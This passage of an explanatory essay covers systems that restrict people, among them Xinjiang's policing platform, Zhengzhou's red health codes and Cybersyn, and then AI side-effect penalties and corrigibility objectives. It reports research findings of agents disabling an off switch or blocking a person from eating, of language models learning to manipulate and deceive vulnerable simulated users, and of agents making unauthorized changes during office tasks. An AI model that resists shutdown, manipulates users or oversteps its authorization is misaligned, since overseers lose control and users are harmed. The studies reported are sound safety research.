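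The tests don't measure whether people gain or lose control over their lives. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest studying that with randomized trials. They also chose unusual values that would not trigger safety refusals, so the results provide little evidence about the filters. They discourage developers from treating the benchmark as a score to maximize, since a model trained only to raise its score might learn to withhold advice from people who had thought carefully before asking.

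## Is the objective at fault, or the institution that uses it?

Anthropic loosened its biology filters two months after it released Fable 5. Robodebt ran at full scale for about three years before a court ruled against it. Both systems had flagged large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong, so false positives alone can't explain why Anthropic's correction came so much sooner. Different critics of such systems have blamed the objective, the data, the powerlessness of the people affected or the intentions of the institution.

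### Four explanations

Werner Ulrich blamed the objective. In 1981 he criticized Cybersyn, a computer system for managing Chile's state-run factories, because its built-in objective appeared to be a "one-sided efficiency of production." *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) reviews this criticism and several others. The operator in the 1,000-household example similarly gave comfort no weight. If the objective is at fault, adding a penalty for people's lost options to it should reduce restriction even when the data and the institution stay the same.

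Researchers who study predictive policing more often blame the data. In the Oakland simulation, the algorithm sent officers back to the neighborhoods where they had already made most of their arrests. If biased data are at fault, restrictions should fall hardest on the groups that officials already watched closely, and using representative records should remove most of the harm.

Patrick Rivett, another critic whom Thomas discusses, asked "Who controls the controller?" The philosopher Karl Popper similarly wanted political theorists to ask how institutions can keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. On this view, what matters is whether people can refuse a decision, leave the system or appeal. If they can, the same software with the same errors should restrict them much less.

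Finally, the institution may have wanted the restriction all along. In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), researcher Maya Wang calls predictive policing platforms a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression in China's Xinjiang region. If restriction is the policy, officials will find reasons to restrict people with or without a score, and evidence that the scores are wrong won't stop them.

Most of the institutions described so far declared a goal narrower than social stability, such as preventing blackouts or recovering overpayments. Chinese officials openly pursue social stability, under the name "stability maintenance", so two Chinese cases provide a contrast.

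### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots there killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghurs carried out a series of deadly attacks in Chinese cities from 2013 on. Since late 2016 the government has detained people in what it describes as a campaign against terrorism, and credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million. Police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose whom to investigate.

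For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company reverse-engineered a copy of the app that connects officials to the platform. The app's code lists what officials must investigate. The researchers couldn't examine the central system, so they don't know how far it relies on complex algorithms. Much of the system appears to follow simple rules. For example, officials must investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else.

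The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, gas stations and electricity meters. The behavior that can trigger a flag includes:

- using an "unusual" amount of electricity
- using a phone registered to someone else, or a phone that the system has lost track of
- leaving one's registered area without police permission
- staying abroad "too long"
- being related to someone who has a new phone number

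When the platform flags unusual electricity use, it sends an official the dates and meter readings. The official investigates, picks a reason from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation and "no explanation", and records whether the police should look further. Like cruise control, the platform at first reacts only to the size of a deviation, so a new freezer and a welding workshop may produce the same flag.

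The consequences depend on how much of a threat the authorities think a person poses. They forbid some people to leave China, their registered area or their homes, and hold others in prisons or camps. At checkpoints, the app can show officers an instruction to collect information from a person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, obtained a secret bulletin with the results for about one week in June 2017. The platform produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706, together 67% of the list. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, they put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and said the camps were vocational training centers that had helped end terrorist incidents in the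 region.

Another leaked document lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and the reasons for their detention. Officials detained one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, because of four calls from a foreign number that turned out to be her sister's. They cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list but accused none of that group of violence. About four-fifths of that group were detained for being related to someone else under suspicion. Prosecutors and courts appear to take no part in these decisions, and detainees have no access to a lawyer.

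If the platform's declared targets are terrorists, the bystander clause clearly applies. The government could avoid that clause by declaring everyone it finds "untrustworthy" a target, but then the excess clause would apply, because preventing violence doesn't require detaining a woman for talking to her sister.

An official in the region told Human Rights Watch that localities had quotas for arrests, so officials began detaining people who argued with neighbors, drank or seemed lazy. This supports the policy explanation, since officials who have to fill a quota will detain people whether or not a flag is accurate. But the same official said staff later became too tired, or too troubled by their consciences, to do the work properly. They cleared people by asking leading questions, such as whether a man the system had lost track of had just been working in the fields. This neglect gave residents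 some protection.

### Zhengzhou's red health codes

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their money. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and more planned to travel there in June. At the time, people in China needed a green code on a phone app to use public transport or enter public places. A red code meant a person might have COVID-19 and had to quarantine.

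In June many depositors' codes turned red for no medical reason. According to an official inquiry reported in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin, who headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic command center, decided with a deputy to turn the codes red. They had two other officials and a manager at a city data company make the change. The red codes went to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had arrived in Henan and 871 were still elsewhere. *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* reports that police removed protesters and sent them home.

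The officials didn't need a new model for this because local governments could alter the rules behind the codes and add their own data, as Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web*. An app designed to keep infected people away from others could therefore keep protesters away from a city. The controlled quantity shifted from infections to the size of a protest, so even a perfect estimate of each person's infection risk would not have changed the outcome.

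No law clearly required people to install the app, but they could hardly travel without it, so they could not realistically leave the system. Appeals offered little more help. The city's hotline told the Global Times that the city had not issued the red codes and could not deal with them. One resident filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority. Publicity did work. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a depositor whose code turned red on June 14, along with those of four relatives. All five codes turned green the same day, after intensive media coverage.

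On June 22 the city's disciplinary authorities announced that Feng had lost his party and government posts. The deputy received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. Two days later a national health official said the codes were only for controlling the epidemic, as Zhang (2022) reports in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*.

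The punishments didn't end the problem. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that codes turned red again in early July, just before a planned gathering of about 400 depositors in Zhengzhou. This time they turned green within minutes of a call to the hotline. The city blamed a system upgrade, which is possible, but the timing made many depositors suspicious. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) reports that by 2024 the demoted deputy was party secretary of the city's culture and tourism bureau.

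The authorities could have reduced the protests by returning the money, which would have restricted no one. DW's *China* reports that they later began to do so, starting with the smallest deposits. For the officials in June, changing 1,317 codes was far easier because, as with the thermostat locks, most of the burden fell on other people.

### Chile's Cybersyn

Governments have also used control theory for different ends. In 1971 Chile's elected socialist government invited Stafford Beer to apply cybernetics to the nationalized part of the economy. Cybersyn linked state-run factories to a mainframe computer through telex machines. Its software tracked figures such as raw material supplies and absenteeism rates. It alerted the factory to a problem and informed the central government if a figure went far outside the acceptable range. Chile never fully implemented the system, as Medina (2011)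 notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, and the project ended when the military overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973.

The critic John Adams called Beer's approach "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" and warned that it would strengthen whoever held it. Thomas replies by separating three questions about freedom, taken from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: whether people can do what they want within the range of choices open to them, how wide that range is, and who sets its limits.

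Ulrich objected that Cybersyn made workers into better tools of production without letting them choose its goals. Thomas thinks this objection overlooks how few choices many Chileans had. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and half of all children under 15 were malnourished, so higher production could have given people options they lacked.

Thomas also applies Popper's definition of political freedom, that citizens can in practice change their government without bloodshed. Allende had lost three presidential elections before winning one, and Thomas finds no sign that Chile's leaders were hostile to democracy. This is a good argument that a state can use control theory without being hostile to political freedom. It doesn't answer Adams's worry, because a ruler's respect for elections gives no protection once someone else controls the system. Cybersyn's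 design might have given some protection, because its figures described factories, so a later government would have found it harder to use against particular people than an app with a code for each person.

### The cases compared

In the table, override, exit and appeal refer to what the affected people could do themselves.

| Case | Controlled quantity | Who bears a false positive or needless restriction | Override | Exit | Appeal | Buffering available | Outcome |
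|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcel lockout | Peak demand | Households that need cooling | None during the event | Leave the program, but not mid-event | Complaints afterward | Batteries, spare plants | About 22,000 customers locked out for an afternoon |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Recorded property crime | People stopped in marked squares | None | Avoid the area | None against a forecast | Better locks, insurance | Police dropped it in 2020 |
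| Chicago's list | Gun violence | People with high scores | None | None | None known | Little | Closed in 2019 |
| Pasco County | Recorded crime | Listed people and their families | None | Move away | Lawsuit, settled after three years | Little | Office admitted violating rights |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Money wrongly paid | Parents and children | None | Give up the benefit | Courts, which failed to protect parents | Pay while checking | Compensation still unfinished |
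| Robodebt | Money wrongly paid | Past and present recipients | None | None from old debts | Courts, after years | Pay staff to check | A$1.76 billion unlawfully claimed |
| Smart Check | Errors in applications | Applicants, through extra checks | None | Don't apply | Recipients' council objected early | Staff review | City ended it after a pilot |
| Facebook moderation | Views of rule-breaking posts | Authors | None | Other platforms | Available but slow | More reviewers | Fewer mistakes and fewer removals since 2025 |
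| Filters on Fable 5 | Dangerous answers | Scientists, students, security staff | Slow, through verification | Other assistants | Complaints | An older model's answers | Biology blocks cut by 85% |
| Xinjiang | Behavior police consider abnormal | Flagged people and their relatives | None | None | None | Some officials quietly cleared people | 15,683 sent to camps in about a week |
| Zhengzhou | Size of a protest | Depositors and their relatives | None | None in practice | Hotline, petition, press | Repay deposits | Codes restored, five people punished |
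| Cybersyn | Factory performance | Factories | Factories could respond first | Unknown | Elections | Stocks of materials | Never completed |

### Where each explanation fails

Blaming the objective fits Xcel and Robodebt, where the measured result left out hot bedrooms and hours spent hunting for payslips. It doesn't fit Zhengzhou, where officials ignored the app's purpose and a better-balanced objective would have changed nothing. It doesn't fit Smart Check well either. Amsterdam had set out to investigate fewer people, and when the pilot flagged more, that objective helped the city notice the failure. In Xinjiang, the authorities could set the penalty for taking away people's options to zero.

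Biased data explain whom a system restricts better than why it restricts anyone. Old arrest records can send patrols to one neighborhood instead of another, but they don't explain why an officer writes a citation for tall grass. Bias in the data can't explain restrictions that were based on correct data. Zhengzhou's officials knew who had money in the banks, and the entry for Ms. T recorded how long her calls lasted, to the second. More accurate data would only have made those restrictions easier to impose. Robodebt started from people's annual incomes, and its main error came from averaging them.

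A lack of power fits more of the cases in the table than any other explanation. The people whom Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority and the Xinjiang police harmed had no override, and no appeal that worked in time. But it explains less well how restrictions begin. Xcel's customers had joined voluntarily and could leave the program, but the company still locked their thermostats, and leaving later would not have cooled their homes during the lockout. Facebook's users could go elsewhere too, and that didn't prevent mistaken removals. Power therefore seems to affect how long a restriction lasts more than whether it starts. A formal right may also add little power, since the Dutch parents could appeal to the courts and still got no relief in time.

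The policy explanation fits Xinjiang's arrest quotas and the instruction to Pasco County's deputies to make people's lives miserable. It fails for Amsterdam, which abandoned Smart Check, and for Meta, which chose to remove fewer posts. In Zhengzhou, a few officials clearly wanted the restriction. The inquiry found that they had acted without authorization, although the events of July and the deputy's later appointment leave some doubt about how seriously the city took the offense. Even where the policy explanation fits, the software matters. Without the platform, officials in Xinjiang would have found it much harder to produce 24,412 names in a week.

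How an institution responds to evidence of its errors is a better guide to its intentions than its outputs alone. Amsterdam and Anthropic changed course within months, while China's government denied that the documents were real. Beer argued that crime and poverty are outputs of a society organized to produce them. That view may help reformers look beyond individual mistakes, but anyone who infers intentions only from outputs will conclude that restriction was the policy in almost every row of the table.

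These failures suggest that the four explanations mostly account for different parts of the problem. A narrow objective or a deliberate policy can start a restriction, biased data help determine whom it affects, and powerlessness allows it to continue. An override or a quick appeal is therefore a sensible first repair, because it can limit the damage from both bad objectives and bad data. It helps least where the institution intends the restriction, since the institution can refuse to provide an override or appeal, or ignore it.

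### Cases that became famous

Most of these cases are here because something went wrong and a journalist, court or researcher found out, and Cybersyn is here because it is famous. They are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often stabilizing systems end up controlling people.

A feature that the cases share isn't necessarily a cause. Most of the objectives in these cases left out people's freedom, but so does the objective of an ordinary thermostat, which harms nobody. To find out how much the omission matters, we would need to know how common it is among systems that never caused a scandal.

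Selecting cases from the news can also make quick appeals seem to prevent failures when they only help repair the damage. Suppose 1,000 agencies use scoring systems and half of them offer a quick appeal. In each half, 50 systems go badly wrong. Where appeals are quick, staff fix most of the problems quietly, and only 5 of the 50 failures reach the news. In the other half, 40 do. Of the 45 failures in the news, 89% had no quick appeal, even though systems in both halves failed equally often.

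Secrecy has the opposite effect, because the failures that people have the least power to challenge may also be the hardest to discover. The figures for that week in Xinjiang became public only because someone leaked them.

Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these problems. Zhengzhou's officials used the same app for a new purpose, and Amsterdam reweighted its training data without changing its goal. A difference between institutions can't explain what changed in either case. A stronger study would pick systems at random from a public list, such as the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, before their outcomes were known, and follow them for several years. It would still miss the systems that governments keep off such lists.

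## How do penalties for side effects lead an AI agent to interfere with people?

In a real institution, the objective, the data and the people in charge are hard to separate. In a simulation, researchers can change the objective and keep everything else the same. Some researchers used this method to test penalties meant to make AI agents more careful, and found that certain penalties gave an agent a reason to stop a person from eating.

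### Rewards and penalties

The agents in these experiments learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The *state* is everything about the agent's surroundings at one moment, including the position of each object. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *reward* is a number it receives after acting. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more total reward.

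Whatever the designer leaves out of the reward counts for nothing, like comfort in the thermostat operator's budget. If an agent is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands in the way, its best policy is to walk into the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but can't list everything else the agent shouldn't disturb. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore studied general penalties. At every step, their agent receives

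r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, and s′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets how much that difference matters. Walking around the vase takes only a little extra time, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect the vase. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

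### Measuring the disturbance

The simplest measure, unreachability, depends on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes n steps, the reachability of y is

R(x; y) = γⁿ

where γ is 1 or slightly less. It is zero if there is no route. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), so it takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action. Breaking one vase costs the agent as much as breaking a hundred.

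Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all N states that the world could be in:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A third measure, attainable utility, replaces the states with a set of possible goals and calculates how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed. Its usual form penalizes gains as well as losses.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner is quickest, but nobody can get it out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting state in either case, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore penalizes both moves equally, so the agent using that measure chose the quicker one, into the corner. With relative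 reachability or attainable utility, the agent pushed the box to the right.

### Taking a person's sushi

Another gridworld represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

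Suppose the baseline is the starting state and the world has 100 possible states, all reachable at the start. (The real grid's numbers differ.) Once the person eats the sushi, no state that contains it can be reached, and 20 states remain reachable. If the agent takes the dish off the belt instead, 70 remain. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty is 0.8 for letting the person eat and 0.3 for removing the dish. If β is 10 and the penalty counts once, the agent scores 50 − 8 = 42 for letting the person eat and 50 − 3 = 47 for removing the dish, so it does better by taking away the person's food.

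Krakovna and colleagues' agents moved the dish under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time, since it gained nothing by moving it, so the penalties caused the interference. The researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best one for each penalty, so poor tuning doesn't explain the result. Both routes to the goal were equally long, so even a tiny penalty could determine which one the agent took.

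Unreachability didn't produce interference, but only because the belt never runs backward, so the starting state was lost whatever the agent did and the penalty stayed at its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, says that the measure passed "arguably, for the wrong reason." A small change to the grid can reverse a result. In an earlier version without the goal square, an agent with a penalty for irreversible changes did take the dish, according to the Future of Life Institute.

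### Changing the baseline

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person eats in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for letting the person eat. The earlier discussion of rolling blackouts used the same comparison.

But this baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They replaced the sushi with a vase that breaks at the end of the belt, and rewarded the agent for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on to break.

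The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has nothing to offset. To catch delayed harm, the penalty also compares forecasts of what will follow with and without the latest action.

The same feature removes the agent's incentive to stop harm already under way. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave the house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues had recommended the stepwise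 baseline in 2018, but this example led them to prefer a baseline of inaction from the start.

| Baseline | Takes the person's sushi | Puts the rescued vase back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, with relative reachability or attainable utility | No | Counts other people's actions as damage |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes, with most versions of the penalty | Can reward undoing good results |
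| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Gives no reason to stop harm already under way |

Relying on the inaction baseline requires a better task reward. If the agent earned points for every moment the vase stayed intact, instead of once for rescuing it, it would lose more than it gained by putting the vase back. A designer can manage this for a vase, but other tasks are harder. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of an agent that finds a cure for cancer. The patients then live longer and do things they would not have done under the baseline, and a designer can hardly list every good consequence in the reward. Krakovna said she had no good answer to this problem.

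Both inaction baselines also require a definition of doing nothing. A gridworld has an action that leaves the agent where it is, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. If the default is a crash, an agent driving the car is not penalized for spilling coffee in it.

Even with inaction as the baseline, an agent can interfere with the people supervising it. In another gridworld, an off switch, representing a human override, would end the run before the agent reached its goal. Agents whose penalty counted only lost options disabled the switch, while those whose penalty also counted gained options left it alone. This is probably because an agent that keeps running has more options than one that has been switched off, and only the second penalty counts those extra options. But penalizing gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want.

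### When a penalty creates an interference incentive

The sushi grid was the best account of what interference meant until the 2020 paper defined it. The paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other things in the same place, so its method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks.

Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let W(π) be the total side-effect reward (or penalty) that policy π would collect from the start if the task itself paid nothing. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy π for which

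W(π) > W(π′)

An agent with no task should not be able to score higher than it would by following the default. If it can, the penalty has created an incentive to do something else.

One of the paper's examples has two states, which we can think of as a full plate and an empty one. A person will empty the plate unless the agent prevents it. Suppose a future task is equally likely to need a full plate or an empty one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a task one step away is worth 0.9 as much. Apart from a factor common to both policies, letting the person eat is worth 0.5, because only the empty-plate task remains possible. Keeping the plate full is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, because the agent can still empty it later. The agent loses its incentive to interfere only if empty-plate tasks are at least ten times as likely as full-plate ones.

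To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could also complete it. The reference agent's plate is empty, so the full-plate task no longer counts. Preventing the person from eating is now worth only 0.45, less than letting them eat, which is still worth 0.5.

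In the paper's version of the sushi grid, taking the dish required a longer route. The program still took it in every run without the reference agent, but never with it. When the future-task rewards were estimated by a small neural network instead of computed exactly, the program took the dish an average of 0.64 times per run without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

The reference agent provably removes the incentive in any deterministic world, where the same actions always lead to the same results, but people are less predictable. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the vase fall when the visitor would have knocked it over, and leave it intact otherwise. An average over both cases doesn't tell the agent which one it is in. A simulation can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but nobody can do that with a real visitor.

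### Clinginess

Alignment researchers call an agent clingy if it stops people from having effects as well as limiting its own. The inaction baseline prevents the simplest kind of clinginess, as in the sushi example. But people also react to what an agent does. If the agent moves a vase into a visitor's reach and the visitor decides to smash it, the penalty has to count the broken vase as either the agent's effect or the visitor's.

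If an agent is penalized for everything that wouldn't have happened without it, including how people react, it has a reason to limit their reactions. Penalizing only its direct effects lets it avoid the penalty by persuading or threatening people into doing the damage. Some researchers saw this as a basic trade-off and worried that the first rule would favor holding people in stasis. Others replied that immobilizing everyone would be an enormous change from what would have happened without the agent, so the first rule might instead discourage undue influence over people.

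The reply seems right about literal stasis, provided that people carry on as normal in the baseline world. But the penalty would be lowest if people did exactly what they would have done without the agent, so the agent would benefit from keeping them close to that course. If a cured patient moved abroad, for example, the penalty would rise, so the agent would have a reason to discourage the move.

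It is also unclear what those lives would have been. If an expensive new AI system did nothing, its developers would probably conclude that it was broken and build another. The baseline would then include whatever the second system did.

A better rule would hold the agent responsible when it coerces the visitor but not when the visitor makes a free choice. Such a rule requires judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about human values. She suggested weighting options based on what people care about. Relative reachability weights every state equally, so a state in which a person has their lunch gets no more weight than any other arrangement of the dish.

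### Rewarding predictability

Some objectives make predictability a goal in itself. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent that keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is, based on what it has seen so far. Its reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a state with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.7 and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6.

Agents trained this way, with no other reward, learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because clearing rows keeps the board looking familiar. In the shooting game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs. The method works in worlds that are already full of surprises. In a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, the agent can score well by doing very little.

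In a game, a player should control falling blocks and fireballs. But in a home or an office, most surprises come from people, and the reward treats these surprises like any others. Berseth and colleagues point out that the result depends on what the agent can observe. A designer could therefore reduce the problem by leaving people's behavior out of the agent's observations.

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied the method to electricity demand. Their simulated agent sets hourly prices for office workers. It earns reward for lowering the building's energy costs, plus a smaller reward for avoiding surprise. The paper states that minimizing the agent's surprise is equivalent to minimizing how much people's energy use changes from day to day. For each hour, the surprise reward is

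−[log σ + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)]

where x is the energy people use, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their use so far. Suppose μ is 10 kilowatt-hours and σ is 1. If people use 13, the agent receives −4.5 for that hour, compared with 0 if they use 10. If their habits become more regular and σ falls to 0.5, using 13 now costs the agent about 17. The more predictable people are, the more the agent loses when they do something different.

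The extra reward roughly halved the training time, and the agent achieved equally low energy costs. But it moved much of the building's consumption to just before the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. The agent made demand more consistent from day to day, but not flatter over the day. It influenced the workers through prices and didn't remove any of their options. The workers were all simulated, so the study can't show how real people would respond.

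A related approach, mean-variance reinforcement learning, accepts a lower average return (the total reward from one attempt) to make returns steadier. A typical objective is

(mean return) − λ × (variance of return)

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points when a hallway is clear and 6 when people are in the way, each half the time. Its mean return is 8 and the variance is 4. It can also lock the hallway door first, which takes time but guarantees 7.5 points. A robot that maximizes the mean leaves the door open. If it instead maximizes the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.25, the open door is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and the locked door 7.5, so the robot locks people out. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that penalizing risk can keep an agent out of trouble but doesn't protect anything its reward leaves out.

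### Incentives to change users

An agent that depends on people's reactions can also gain by changing those people. In the experiments described earlier, Krueger and colleagues found that a program could steer what it was predicting once a selection process rewarded later results. An obvious remedy is making an agent consider only its immediate reward, since the benefits of influencing people usually come later.

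Researchers tested this remedy by setting agents to value only the present reward in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round, while cooperating raises the reward in the next one. An agent that ignored the future would always defect, but some learning methods produced agents that cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to *preserve* them. The second agent would have a reason to keep people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument. This is the same problem as in the sushi example, except that the agent would be preserving a person's opinions instead of a dish.

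If preferences can change, it is also unclear which ones an agent should satisfy. Suppose a video app gets someone who loves long documentaries to prefer short clips. The app is doing well by the person's new preferences, but the change is a loss by their old ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define an AI system's goal in such cases. Each either risks allowing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

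In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found a similar incentive in language models. They trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately. A tester could easily miss this behavior, since a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

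### From gridworlds to language-model agents

A gridworld is small enough for an agent to find the best policy exactly, so researchers can use one to prove that an objective contains a bad incentive, but not to estimate how often a deployed system would act on that incentive. Exact relative reachability is impractical in larger worlds because it compares every pair of states, and a world with a million states has about a trillion pairs. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports progress with a version of attainable utility that protects a single learned goal instead of many.

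The agents that companies now deploy are mostly language models that use software tools. Their earlier training also affects their behavior, so they may not act like an agent that has learned only from a reward and a penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured their side effects more directly. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it listed the changes the user had authorized and counted any other change as a violation.

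The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two had the same subject, even though the models had instructions to ask if a request was unclear. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. These rates may not hold for newer models.

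A list of authorized changes avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, but someone has to write it, and people can disagree about what a request allows. In a sample of 78 changes on which at least two of three human reviewers agreed, their verdict matched the list in 72 cases. Telling three of the models to confirm changes with the user first reduced violations by 52 to 71%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

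These tests measure whether an agent does more than the user asked, but not whether it stops other people from doing things. A similar benchmark could test that by having a simulated colleague cancel a meeting or delete a file while the agent works on something unrelated. An agent with an interference incentive would block the cancellation or restore the file, even though nobody asked it to.

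## Can an objective protect people's freedom to act?

In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the penalties that led an agent to take a person's sushi counted states of the world or the agent's own abilities, not what the person could do. Researchers have proposed objectives that protect people's options more directly. A designer can penalize the agent for options people lose, constrain overrides regardless of the potential gain, have the agent learn what people want, or reward it for what people are able to do.

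A power shortage is a hard test for all of these, because a temporary lock may prevent a worse loss. Suppose a street has 100 homes with controllable thermostats. As in the Colorado estimate, adjusting about seven thermostats saves as much power as cutting off one home. The operator has three choices:

- **Do nothing.** 14 homes lose power for five hours.
- **Adjust all 100 thermostats but allow overrides.** If 20 households override, the operator gets four-fifths of the savings, and about 3 homes lose power.
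- **Lock all 100 thermostats.** Nobody loses power, and nobody can override.

### A price on lost options

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to an agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is one possible account of how well others can do from s′ onward, P(V) is the probability that it is right, and γ discounts the future. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to how others do. At zero, the agent ignores everyone else. At a higher value, it might return a tool to the shed because someone else may need it. With α₂ above zero, letting a person eat their sushi improves the agent's score, provided V reflects that people want to eat.

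Anderson and colleagues put the cost of outages at $4.30 a kilowatt-hour, so a home that would have used 15 kilowatt-hours during the blackout loses $64.50. The lock prevents this loss in three homes, a gain of about $194, but takes the override from 20 households that would have used it. At that price, the lock is a net gain if losing the override costs those 20 households less than about $9.70 each on average.

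That average can hide a serious loss. If one of the 20 would lose $100 and the others $1.50 each, the total is $128.50 and the lock still scores better. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that counts only the worst-off person. It would rule out the lock if the lock left someone worse off than anyone in the three homes without power. In both versions, a designer must supply the possible values of V.

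### Overrides that no gain can buy

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five aims: deferring to a person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The weights on these aims differ enough that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience.

For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions in the simplest case. Waiting for a person's decision instead of acting alone gains 2 × 43 = 86 points, while truthfulness, caution and the task can together change the score by at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85. The aim of keeping the switch working never counts against waiting.

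A finite penalty works here because the task reward has a limit. Without that limit, a large enough reward would outweigh any finite penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) therefore proposes a strict order of priority. The agent first compares actions by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

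Nayebi proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average, or do good on average and still resist correction. To show that his agent is beneficial, he has to assume that a vigilant person switches it off whenever that would be better, and that switching it off isn't itself harmful. The first assumption fails in a household that doesn't know its thermostat has changed.

Under a rule against removing overrides, the operator on the street could not use the lock and should choose the adjustment that people can undo. This would hold even if 50 homes were about to lose power and only one household wanted to override. The rule also has to specify whether a blackout counts as removing an override. If it does, all three choices break the rule, and the operator needs another way to choose. An exception for emergencies would help, but whoever declares the emergency would then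 decide when the protection applies.

### Learning what people want

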